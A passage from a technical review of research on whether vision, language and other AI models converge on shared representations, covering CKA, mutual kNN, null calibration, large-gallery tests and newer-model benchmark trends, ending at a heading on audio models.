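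They take this as support for the view that models are converging on a more accurate representation of reality. The correlation fits that view, but it would also appear if larger and better-trained models simply improved at everything, including tasks unrelated to vision. Showing that alignment itself matters would require comparing language models that predict text equally well but differ in how well they align with vision.

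### Matching pictures to captions without training

A separate group, Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, using a different score and different text models. Earlier work had connected a vision model to a language model with a linear map trained on three million captioned pictures, and the group asked whether that training was necessary.

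They first measured CKA on pictures and captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. DINOv2 and the text-only encoder All-Roberta-large-v1 scored 0.706. CLIP's image encoder scored 0.677 with the same text encoder, so a vision model that had never learned from text scored about as high as one trained on captions. To check that the score depended on matching pictures with their captions, they shuffled 5,000 pairs. CKA fell from 0.72 to 0.27 when they shuffled 40% of the items, and to 0.01 when they shuffled them all.

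A CKA of 0.7 could still reflect only a few broad distinctions, such as food versus sport. The second experiment by Maniparambil and colleagues is more demanding. They took 500 pictures and their captions, shuffled the captions and tried to recover the right order using only the similarities within each model. They gave an algorithm another 320 correctly matched pairs as a starting point, and it searched for the order of the shuffled captions that gave the highest CKA. There are far too many possible orders to check them all, so the search finds only an approximate answer. Guessing would get one caption in 500 right on average, or 0.2%.

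| Image encoder | What it learned from | Correct matches on COCO | Correct matches on NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Pictures without labels | 66.0% | 57.7% |
| ConvNeXt | Pictures with category labels | 66.1% | 46.7% |
| CLIP's image encoder | Captioned pictures | 72.3% | 67.3% |

The method also worked on NoCaps, which contains kinds of object that COCO lacks, even though the 320 known pairs still came from COCO. For comparison, CLIP's image encoder matched 97.1% of the COCO captions when paired with its own text encoder. The method was "without training" in the sense that nobody trained a map between the models, but it did rely on the 320 matched pairs. A linear map fitted to the same number of pairs matched only 45.1% of the captions for DINOv2. The similarity tables contained information about individual pictures and captions, not just a few broad categories.

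The agreement was strongest in the later layers of the vision model. The method matched about 67% of captions when it used the last DINOv2 layer tested, but under 1% when it used an early layer. Lenc and Vedaldi had found the opposite pattern when comparing vision networks with each other: the early layers were the most interchangeable. Both findings make sense if early layers respond to edges and textures, which other vision models also need but captions rarely mention.

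The vision model's training task also mattered. A transformer trained to classify pictures matched 35.3% of the captions, against 26.5% for a model trained to locate objects, 22.7% for one trained to estimate depth and 16.8% for one trained to divide scenes into regions. These models also differed in their training data, so the task may not be the only cause. But the result suggests that language models agree better with vision models that learn what a picture contains than with those that learn where things are.

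Maniparambil and colleagues agree with Huh and colleagues that better vision models are closer to language. In their tests, vision models trained on more pictures generally scored higher, and a carefully selected dataset worked better than an unselected one of the same size. But the size of the text model made little difference. DINOv2's similarity score, measured by CKA, was 0.660 with a text encoder of 335 million parameters and 0.677 with one from the same family more than 14 times larger.

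This may not contradict the rise with language skill that Huh and colleagues reported. Most of the text encoders in the CKA study, including the two just compared, had been trained to give related sentences similar vectors, so even the small ones may represent a caption well. Huh and colleagues used models trained to predict the next word, and averaged their vectors over each caption. With such models, language skill could affect how well the averaged vector captures the caption's meaning more than it does with the text encoders. The two studies also used different scores, so neither shows whether making a language model larger, in itself, brings it closer to vision.

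## How much of the measured agreement is an effect of model size?

The main evidence for convergence is that similarity scores rise as models become more capable. But more capable models also tend to be larger, and some scores rise with size even when two models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues attributed this problem to the greater width (more neurons per layer) and depth (more layers) of larger networks. When they corrected for both, the upward trend in neighbour-based scores was almost unchanged, but the trend in CKA became much weaker.

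### Wide representations look similar by chance

Maria Brbić, who heads the laboratory behind the study, recalls in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that the work began with a question. If two random models have never been trained on any data, she asked, "why should a metric report non-zero similarity?"

Linear CKA does this because of how it adds up small coincidences. One way to calculate it is to measure how each neuron in one model varies with each neuron in the other, square the results and add them. With unlimited data, these covariances would all be zero for unrelated models. With only n items, each comes out slightly above or below zero by chance. Squaring makes them all positive, so they accumulate instead of cancelling out. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for independent neurons with a variance of 1, the sum averages

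d_A × d_B / (n − 1)

where d_A and d_B are the widths of the two models. CKA then divides this sum by a measure of each model's own variation, which leaves a chance level of order d/n.

If both models have d independent neurons of equal variance and are compared on n items, the chance level is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would score about 0.2 with 256 neurons each, 0.5 with 1,024 and 0.8 with 4,096. The models in the original vision-language comparison had between about 0.2 and 8 neurons per item, so the effect of model size could be large.

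The effect is smaller in real networks, whose neurons tend to vary together. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA after shuffling the pairs:

chance CKA = √(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1)

Here P is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions a model's vectors effectively vary in. If two layers have 4,096 neurons each but their vectors effectively vary in only 50 directions, their chance level is about 0.05, not 0.8. Even so, when Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers of different widths on the same 1,024 pictures, the chance level rose with width (correlation 0.88).

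Width also inflates CKA when two models do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which both models receive the same signal plus independent noise. If the number of items stays fixed, CKA approaches 1 as the models become wider, no matter how weak the signal is.

Mutual kNN largely avoids the problem because it compares neighbour lists of a fixed length k, so its chance level, k/(n − 1), is the same at any width. Global scores differ in how vulnerable they are. In tests on random data, the chance level of RSA stayed near zero as width increased, while that of Procrustes similarity rose.

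### Deeper models offer more chances of a match

Huh and colleagues reported the highest score over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs. If two unrelated models have L_A and L_B layers, and so M = L_A × L_B pairs, Gröger and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the expected maximum is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures the spread of chance scores and C is a constant. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. Going from two 12-layer models, with 144 pairs of layers, to models with 24 and 32 layers, with 768 pairs, raises the second term by only about 16%. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so 768 pairs offer fewer than 768 independent chances of a high score.

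Depth therefore probably matters less than width, but the two effects compound. Each pair of wide layers is expected to score above zero by chance alone, and a deeper model has more such pairs to choose from.

### How null calibration works

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the same pair of models would score if the pairing between items carried no information. They call the method null calibration. For a single pair of layers, it has four steps:

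1. Calculate the score s for the correctly paired items.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's table, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and calculate the score again. Repeat this several hundred times.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and take the value about 95% of the way up as the threshold t. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Rescale the real score to (s − t)/(1 − t), and replace any negative result with 0.

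A perfect score of 1 stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. Two unrelated models have at most a 5% chance of getting a score above 0. The method needs no formula for the chance level, so researchers can apply it to any score with a known maximum.

When the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, each shuffled score must also be the highest over all pairs. In each round, the researcher shuffles the items once, applies that order to every layer of the second model, recalculates all the layer scores and keeps the highest. Sharing one order preserves the resemblance between layers. If each layer had its own random order, the layer scores would be more nearly independent, and the threshold would probably be too high. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work either. In a simulation with unrelated models, scores calculated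 that way still rose with depth.

Some invented numbers show how calibration can remove a trend.

| Score and models | Raw score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, smaller models | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| CKA, larger models | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Mutual kNN, smaller models | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| Mutual kNN, larger models | 0.16 | 0.012 | 0.15 |

For the larger models, the calibrated CKA is (0.40 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or 0.08. The raw CKA rises by a third between the smaller and the larger models, but the threshold rises just as fast, so the calibrated score stays the same. That score is above zero, so it still indicates some agreement, but it doesn't show that agreement increases with model size. For mutual kNN, the threshold is low and doesn't change, so calibration makes little difference.

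The method assumes the items are interchangeable. If a dataset contains, for example, twenty pictures of each kind of object, the shuffling has to take those groups into account, or the threshold may be wrong.

### The vision-language result after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to the models and the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues had used. Twelve language models and 17 vision models gave 204 pairs. They measured how closely each score tracked the language models' ability, before and after calibration.

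| Score | Correlation with language ability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (DINOv2 models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Cycle-kNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The trend in mutual kNN that Huh and colleagues reported is therefore not an effect of width or depth. In this analysis, the trend in CKA is mostly such an effect, although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. All 204 pairs also scored significantly above chance on both measures, so vision and language models do share some large-scale structure. There is much less evidence that they share more of it as they improve.

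Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,024 captioned videos and VideoMAE, a video model that comes in four sizes. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with model ability. Calibrated mutual kNN rose with language ability for the two larger video models but stayed low for the two smaller ones with every language model, so the smaller video models seem to have limited the agreement.

### Shared neighbours without shared distances

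Two models can score well on mutual kNN even when they place the shared neighbours at different distances. Gröger and colleagues tested for this with a version of CKA in which similarity falls off steeply with distance, so that only very close items count. At the steepest setting, raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were about 0, and most pairs of models did no better than chance. They concluded that models match in which items are near each other but not in the distances between them.

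This test is not very convincing on its own. If similarity falls off so steeply that each item is similar only to itself, every model produces almost the same table. That would explain why the raw scores were near 1, but the test would then have little chance of detecting real agreement about distances. Later work by You and colleagues tested the same idea more directly.

### The Aristotelian hypothesis

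Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships. They named it after Plato's student Aristotle, who discussed relations between things in his *Categories*.

Gröger and colleagues describe the Aristotelian hypothesis as refining the Platonic one, not refuting it. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on neighbours, but not the reverse, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one. Evidence that neighbours converge therefore supports both, and the case for preferring the weaker Aristotelian hypothesis depends on how much weight to give the loss of the CKA trend. Gröger and colleagues say only that they found little evidence of global convergence in the setting they studied. EPFL goes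 further, saying the findings suggest that AI systems do not converge on a single universal representation.

Before publishing, the team contacted the MIT researchers who proposed the original hypothesis. Brbić described their response as "very constructive", though this is a second-hand account. Isola, the original paper's senior author, has since co-written *Shared geometry as a Rosetta stone* (2026), which, according to Shi and colleagues, uses a form of CKA whose chance level is zero. So at least one of the MIT researchers now corrects for the inflation while still using a global score.

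### Is the difference about scale or about distances?

You et al. (September 2026) point out that mutual kNN and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual kNN is local and compares only which items are related, while CKA is global and compares numerical similarities. If the trend in one measure survives calibration and the trend in the other does not, either difference could be the reason.

To separate the two, they needed a score that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. It is built by adding links from shortest to longest, skipping any between items already connected. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

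In the earlier example with three animals and three vehicles, both models' trees link dog to wolf, wolf to fox, car to van and van to bus. The fifth link, which joins the animals to the vehicles, runs from fox to car in model A but from dog to bus in model B. The trees share four of their five links, so the score is 0.8.

You et al. calculated this score for the same 204 pairs of vision and language models and calibrated it the same way. All pairs scored significantly above chance, and the score generally rose with model size. It also tracked mutual kNN closely, with a rank correlation of 0.968. They concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the structure that connects the whole dataset.

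They then added distances to both scores. Instead of counting every shared neighbour or link as 1, they gave it a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

weight = exp(−|log(d_A/d_B)| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the distances in the two models, rescaled to a common scale, and τ sets the tolerance for differences between them. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 with τ = 1, 0.39 with τ = 0.1 and almost 0 with τ = 0.01.

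| Tolerance τ | Share of the neighbour score left | Share of the spanning-tree score left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter standard is bound to lower the scores, so one can conclude little from the drop alone. The percentages are roughly what one would expect if the distances typically differed by 10 to 20%. A difference that small is not strong evidence of agreement, because even unrelated items tend to be at similar distances from one another in high-dimensional spaces.

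The trend with model size is more informative. As You and colleagues tightened the tolerance, alignment rose less with model size on both scores. This supports the claim by Gröger and colleagues that agreement about which items are neighbours increases with model size, but agreement about distances does not increase as much. It also suggests that the distinction between relations and distances matters more than the one between local and global. The results were similar for 143 pairs of video and text models.

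### Most shared links are nearest neighbours

Shi and colleagues (October 2026) examined whether the spanning tree is a separate test of global structure. They ranked the tests by strictness in a lattice, where some tests are neither stricter nor less strict than each other. Comparing neighbour lists and comparing spanning trees are both less strict than comparing the order of all distances, and passing one of these two tests does not guarantee passing the other.

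The two overlap heavily, though, because a spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. In the example with animals and vehicles, all four shared links are of this kind, and the only link that connects the two groups differs from model to model. In real models, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links across 136 vision-language pairs joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

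That explains much of the close correlation between the two scores and weakens the case for global convergence. The other links still matched more often than chance in at least 93% of the pairs, so some agreement extended beyond nearest neighbours. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement rises with model size.

They also checked whether the models' distances differ only because one model stretches them. Gröger and colleagues had suggested that different training methods may produce different distance scales but preserve the order of an item's neighbours. If so, a curve that converts one model's distances to the other's without changing their order should account for much of the discrepancy. Allowing any such curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line did. The models therefore differ in the order of many distances as well as in their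 sizes.

### Can calibration remove too much?

Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence, because the highest real score and the highest shuffled score can come from different layers. Two layers that match well may vary in few directions and so have a low chance level. But the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, typically those that vary in the most directions. If that level rises quickly with model size, calibration can remove or even reverse a real trend in the layers that match.

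Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models by measuring the rank correlation between CKA and model size. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA and from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1. For Pythia, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, because the raw scores rose much faster than the threshold. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the calibrated trend had the same sign as the raw one in all four families.

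They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. The trends for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA are based on only three model sizes each, so they could easily be due to chance. But given the result for fixed layers, the loss of the CKA trend is not good evidence that large-scale structure has stopped converging. Calibration should barely affect the version of CKA that corrects for small samples, because its chance level is already zero. Its trend moved by no more than 0.06 in the four families studied by Shi and colleagues, but Gröger and colleagues saw it fall from 0.65 to −0.01. This conflict is unexplained, although one team measured trends by size within each family and the other by ability across all the models, which may account for some of the gap.

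The trend in mutual kNN can also depend on technical choices. Huh and colleagues had capped extreme activations before comparing models. For BLOOMZ models compared halfway through the network, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between mutual kNN and model size with the capping, but −0.92 without it. CKA's correlation with model size reversed in the same way. This result comes from one model family at one depth, but null calibration would not have revealed the problem, because it corrects only for the score expected by chance.

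### A test on galaxies

All these comparisons measured a model's quality by its size or its skill with language. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, used physical measurements instead. They gave models from ten families images of galaxies taken by different telescopes. Only one of the image models had been trained mainly on galaxy images. For each model, they fitted a linear formula that used its vectors to predict three known properties of 45,000 galaxies: redshift (which indicates distance), the total mass of the stars, and the rate of star formation relative to that mass.

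Larger models generally predicted these properties better. Within a family, models that made better predictions also had more neighbours in common. The rank correlations between calibrated mutual kNN and prediction quality were 0.68 to 0.72 in three sky surveys. Calibrated CKA had no significant relationship with prediction quality.

Borrell and colleagues also compared the image models with a model trained on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. Image models that better predicted the galaxies' physical properties shared more neighbours with the spectrum model. This relationship held after accounting for the number of parameters and the model family, so size alone does not explain it. Because images and spectra look nothing alike, the relationship is also evidence that the neighbours reflect something about the galaxies.

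However, the trend did not hold for every family. Borrell and colleagues found that alignment rose with each step up in size in 51 of 69 comparisons for most families, but in only 9 of 27 for DINOv3. They left DINOv3 out of later tests, so the correlations above describe the families that broadly followed the trend. The smaller DINOv3 models had learned by imitating the largest one, and the larger of them resembled it more but resembled models from other families less. PaliGemma, which combines an image encoder with a language model, was another exception. Its larger versions have a larger language model but an image encoder of the same size, and the largest version predicted the galaxies' properties less well than the smaller ones.

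## Does the agreement reach fine detail?

Most of the vision-language results so far come from about a thousand pictures and captions. In a gallery of 1,024 items, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may resemble it only loosely. Two models that share such neighbours may agree on finer distinctions or only on broad categories. To find out which, Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with galleries of up to 15 million items.

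### Why a small gallery hides disagreement

Their example is a photograph of a car. If the gallery contains few other cars, the vision model and the language model will probably have the same nearest neighbour, because there is no better match for either. In a larger gallery with many cars, the nearest picture may show a different car in the same pose, while the nearest caption describes the same model of car in another pose. Both matches are better than the old ones, but they are different items, so mutual kNN falls.

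Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions as queries. They looked for neighbours first among a million Wikipedia pairs and then among 15 million pairs from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, after removing duplicates. With a million pairs, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2, and that between a caption and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA-3B.

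When the gallery grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, mutual kNN between the two models at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour per item to about one for every twelve items. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But the score was stable when k grew with the gallery so that it always covered the closest 1% of items. At 15 million items, this means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours.

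A stricter test lowers most scores, so Koepke and colleagues also ran it on pairs of models from the same modality as a control. With k = 1, these scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the gallery grew to a million items, with two sizes of DINOv2 at the lower end and two sizes of OpenLLaMA at the upper end. Same-modality scores fell by half at most, while the vision-language score fell about 50-fold. However, two models of the same modality receive identical inputs, while a picture and its caption carry different information. A harder control would give two language models different captions of the same pictures. If their agreement also fell sharply, the difference in inputs would be enough to explain the result.

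The remaining agreement is still far above chance. With ten neighbours among 15 million items, the score expected by chance is below one in a million, so a score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues put the ratio at about 800, which would be right for a gallery of a million. They argue that the ratio is irrelevant because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Most of the remaining matches they examined were near-duplicates they had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

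Reselecting the best layers for each gallery, applying null calibration, or using larger models and models from other families didn't change the pattern. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of nearly 500 words raised the scores but didn't stop the fall. Tests with up to 100,000 videos or sound recordings gave similar results.

The link with language ability also depends on the level of detail. In the million-item gallery, better language models tended to align more closely with DINOv2 at k = 10,000, but not at k = 10. This affects how to read the finding by Gröger and colleagues that models converge on local neighbourhoods. Those neighbourhoods were local compared with a whole similarity table, but most covered about 1% of the gallery, which is still coarse.

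### Broad distinctions and finer order

Koepke and colleagues then examined what the remaining agreement consists of. They used ImageNet pictures from 1,000 labelled categories and had Google's Gemini describe each one at several lengths, from one short sentence to more than 1,000 words. They compared the vision model DINOv2 with 12 language models, using the agreement between vision models as a ceiling.

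| Score | Vision-language agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA between category averages | about 84% |
| RSA within each category | 77–85% |
| RSA over all pictures | 51–58% |

To find where the models agree, researchers rebuilt each model's vectors from only its largest directions of variation. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Across the 12 language models, RSA peaked at three directions in 23 of 24 tests.

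Each modality seems to have a consistent finer structure that the other doesn't share. If the extra directions were just noise, they should also have lowered agreement between two vision models or two language models, but in Koepke and colleagues' comparison those pairs lost at most 0.02. The researchers also argue against noise on the grounds that each model's distances moved closer to its own final distances as they added directions. This is less convincing, because it would happen even with noise.

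The models share more than three directions, though, and their agreement seems to fade gradually. Herbst and colleagues found that mutual kNN on Wikipedia pictures was largely preserved when they compressed the language vectors to about 100 dimensions, but dropped sharply under much stronger compression. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained an image model and a text model separately on photographs and captions from Flickr, then rotated one set of vectors to match the other. The correlation was 0.70 along the text model's largest direction and fell to about 0.1 by the 60th.

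Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on categories but organise the items within them differently. Their figures only partly support this, because agreement came closer to the ceiling within categories than over all pictures. In a sample with 15 pictures from each of 1,000 categories, only about 0.1% of pairs come from the same category. RSA over all pictures therefore depends almost entirely on similarities between individual pictures from different categories, such as whether a dog on a beach is closer to a boat or to a sofa. The gap to the ceiling is largest for these comparisons, and it shrinks when one averages the pictures in each category. The models seem to differ most in how much a picture's particular features, such as its setting, affect its similarity to pictures of other things.

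Agreement rose with caption length up to 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, longer generated captions raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, with little gain beyond about 250 words. Koepke and colleagues infer that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information, not from what the captions omit. This is probably their best evidence for that view, but it isn't conclusive. They averaged each caption into a single vector, so the 700th word can have little effect, and DINOv2's vector may lack the details that longer captions add.

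### Do newer language models continue the trend?

Huh and colleagues predicted that alignment with vision would keep rising as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models, using the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and ten neighbours. They fitted a straight line relating benchmark results to alignment with DINOv2 for 19 models from the original study, then checked how well it predicted the alignment of 36 newer models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

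They measured the fit by R², which is 1 if the line's predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than assigning every model the group's average alignment, and negative if they are worse than that.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R², original models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
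| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School-level maths | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend for better language models to be more aligned with DINOv2 partly continues on Wikitext and HellaSwag, which are close to what language models learn in their main training. On the other four benchmarks, models that beat the best of the original group were no more aligned with DINOv2.

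R² was negative on all six benchmarks even when Koepke and colleagues tested only newer models without further training to follow instructions or to reason. Many newer models have had such training, which might have moved them away from vision. R² was also negative on all six when they measured alignment by calibrated RSA or CKA, although CKA had shown little trend among the original models.

A negative R² doesn't rule out a rise in alignment, because the newer models could follow a flatter line that still slopes upward. Koepke and colleagues also held the vision model fixed in each comparison. Alignment levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2 they tried, but they did not test whether it would keep rising if vision models improved too. Huh and colleagues expected convergence as both vision and language models improved.

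Herbst and colleagues got a more favourable result with 21 language models and a newer vision model, DINOv3. On DOCCI, a set of pictures with long, detailed captions written by people, the language models' alignment with DINOv3 correlated with their MMLU scores at 0.66 and with their ARC scores at 0.73. The correlation with MMLU was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pictures and a statistically insignificant 0.26 on CC3M, a set with short machine-written captions. It was still 0.59 on DOCCI when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. They found no significant correlation with GSM8K scores on DOCCI, perhaps because arithmetic depends less on knowledge that pictures also carry.

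These results conflict less than they seem to. Herbst and colleagues measured whether alignment rises with ability across models that include older, weaker ones such as BLOOMZ. Koepke and colleagues tested whether the newest models follow the trend line fitted to older ones. Both could be right if alignment rises at first and then flattens. Herbst and colleagues also measured alignment using ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so the trend they found concerns coarse agreement.

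### One picture, many captions

The standard test gives each picture exactly one caption, but real data don't match pictures to captions one to one. In the Wikipedia collection that Koepke and colleagues used, about a quarter of the pictures had more than one caption, and 7% of the captions belonged to more than one picture. One caption, "Coat of arms", belonged to 2,716 pictures.

The test without one-to-one pairs used CycleReward, a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real picture and 12 generated pictures for each text prompt. Adding captions for each picture lowered mutual kNN (k = 10) from 0.110 to 0.008, and adding pictures for each prompt lowered it from 0.119 to 0.012.

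We can infer little about the models from this fall. If a picture has 11 captions, the ten nearest neighbours of one caption may well be the other ten. But the picture itself is the query on the vision side, so its nearest neighbours must be other pictures. The two lists then have nothing in common, even if both models represent everything sensibly. RSA and CKA barely changed as captions or pictures were added. CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 with extra captions, and between 0.63 and 0.66 with extra pictures. Koepke and colleagues accept that the fall reflects a limitation of mutual kNN, not weaker alignment.

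He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, also studied pictures with several captions. They took 1,000 COCO pictures, each with five human-written captions, and averaged the language model's vectors for each picture's captions. Alignment rose with every caption they added. When they added up to ten more captions from Gemini and predicted language vectors from vision vectors, alignment levelled off after about ten captions in total. Averaging the vectors of several pictures generated from each caption also raised alignment, up to about seven pictures. When they shuffled which pictures went with which captions, alignment stayed near zero however many vectors they averaged, so averaging alone does not raise the score.

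Koepke et al. added each extra caption to the gallery as a separate item, which created more close competitors. He et al. instead merged the captions into one vector, which restored the one-to-one pairing and removed some of the detail specific to each wording. The gain in He et al. therefore shows that the content common to several captions matches the picture better than a single caption does, but not that the models agree on how to order the individual captions.

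He and colleagues also used a different score. They fitted a linear map that predicts one model's vectors from the other's, rather than counting neighbours. They used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients to avoid overfitting, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual values on items they had left out. The map can give weight to whatever the two models share and ignore the rest, so it can succeed even if the models' nearest neighbours differ. The main tests gave similar results with CKA, which involves no fitting, though averaging pictures helped less. But their sets never exceeded 1,000 pictures or prompts, so none of these tests covers the level of detail at which mutual kNN collapsed.

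A shorter paper by the same three researchers, *Many-to-Many, Yet Convergent* (2025), describes alignment as persisting "at a finer grain". The main evidence comes from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people chose the better of two generated pictures for the same prompt. Across 1,000 prompts, the preferred pictures aligned better with the prompts than the rejected ones did, for all eight pairs of models. The models may share fine distinctions of meaning with people, but people may also prefer clearer or more realistic pictures, which a vision model may represent better for reasons unrelated to the prompt. The paper also reports a similar result for captions, using CLIP's scores in place of human judgements, but CLIP was trained to match pictures with text, so its scores are not an independent test.

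Several captions can also help during training. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text model to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same picture. The 109-million-parameter model reached a mutual kNN of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than 600 times larger. So if alignment levels off among large language models, the cause may be their training task rather than a limit on what text and images share. However, the text model had indirect help from vision. It never received an image, but Balestriero and LeCun used pictures to decide which texts belonged together, and an image-captioning model had written two of the three texts for each picture.

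### Appearance, objects and word order

He and colleagues also altered the pictures and captions to find out what the agreement depends on. Turning the pictures grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not noticeably reduce alignment in their main tests. Alignment fell when they kept only the foreground objects, such as people and cars, and fell more when they kept only the background, such as grass and walls. In repeat tests with Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM language models, turning the pictures grey lowered alignment slightly, perhaps because captions often mention colours.

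One study altered captions by keeping only the nouns, keeping only the nouns and verbs, or scrambling all the words. In the main tests, these changes lowered alignment only when language vectors were predicted from vision vectors, and scrambling lowered it most. The altered captions predicted vision vectors about as well as the originals did. A list of the things in a picture therefore seems to contain much of what these language models share with vision models, even without the word order that distinguishes "a dog chases a man" from "a man chases a dog". With the other language models, every change lowered alignment in both directions, so word order does contribute to alignment in some cases.

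These tests support the view that the agreement concerns what a picture contains and not just its colours or orientation. They don't show how precise the agreement is, because removing all the foreground objects is a drastic change. It would probably affect even a model that distinguished only between broad kinds of scene.

### Must convergence include fine detail?

Koepke and colleagues argue that if two models had the same representation, they would agree on nearest neighbours in a gallery of any size, as well as on broad categories. They regard agreement on categories as expected, given how much internet content the training sets share. In their view, vision and language models have overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the perceptual world of a particular kind of animal. Alexei Efros, a co-author who once advised three of the four researchers behind the original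 hypothesis, made a similar point to Quanta Magazine, noting that people still visit art museums when they could read the catalogue.

Isola told Quanta that "the endeavor of science is to find the universals" and that differences between models have less explanatory power. Huh and colleagues had also allowed that alignment could be limited when the two inputs contain different information. On that reading, the loss of agreement in large galleries shows where the limit lies and does not refute the hypothesis.

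Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that larger models will not remove this limit, because it comes from the data. In one of their examples, two pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their captions have a similarity of only 0.44, since one describes red double-decker buses and the other an old building at night. In another, two captions about a small bird on a branch have a similarity of 0.97, but their pictures have a similarity of −0.06. The caption "green" also cannot convey which shade of green fills a picture. They conclude that a strong version of the hypothesis is false, although partial alignment probably exists.

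Their examples are clear, but their overall measurement is less persuasive. They calculated the typical difference between two models' cosine similarities for the same pairs of items. This difference was about three times as large between DINOv3 and a text model as between two models of one modality, but about eleven times as large between DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, even though both are vision models. The measure probably reflects how widely each model's similarities vary as well as which items it treats as alike.

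Missing information may not explain the whole gap either. Herbst and colleagues measured mutual kNN for models trained to match pictures with text. On DOCCI, CLIP scored 0.29, slightly below the best pairs of separately trained models, which scored above 0.3. So a model can be good at matching pictures to captions and still score low. But a newer jointly trained model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, reached 0.45 on the same data. The pictures and captions evidently share enough information for more agreement than separate training has produced.

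The results from larger galleries contradict the claim that vision and language models already have the same representation, and the levelling off among newer language models weakens the claim that they are steadily approaching one. The models do agree on broad structure, and this still needs explaining. Overlapping internet content may be part of the explanation, but DINOv2 learned from pictures without captions or category labels, so nothing in its training indicated which pictures people would describe in similar words.

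Koepke and colleagues propose a test that could show whether vision and language models disagree because text leaves out information or because the models organise the same information differently. A system would turn a picture into text, perhaps of under a thousand words, and then try to reconstruct the picture from the text alone. If the reconstruction were nearly perfect, the text would contain almost everything in the picture, so any remaining disagreement would have to come from how the models organise that information.

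## Do audio models share structure with language and vision models?

If vision and language models agree on broad categories because images and text reflect the same world, we would expect audio models to agree with them too. Audio models do agree with language models more than chance would predict, but this agreement seems weaker than the agreement between vision and language models. Much less is known about whether audio models agree with vision models.

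### Matching unfamiliar sounds to their names

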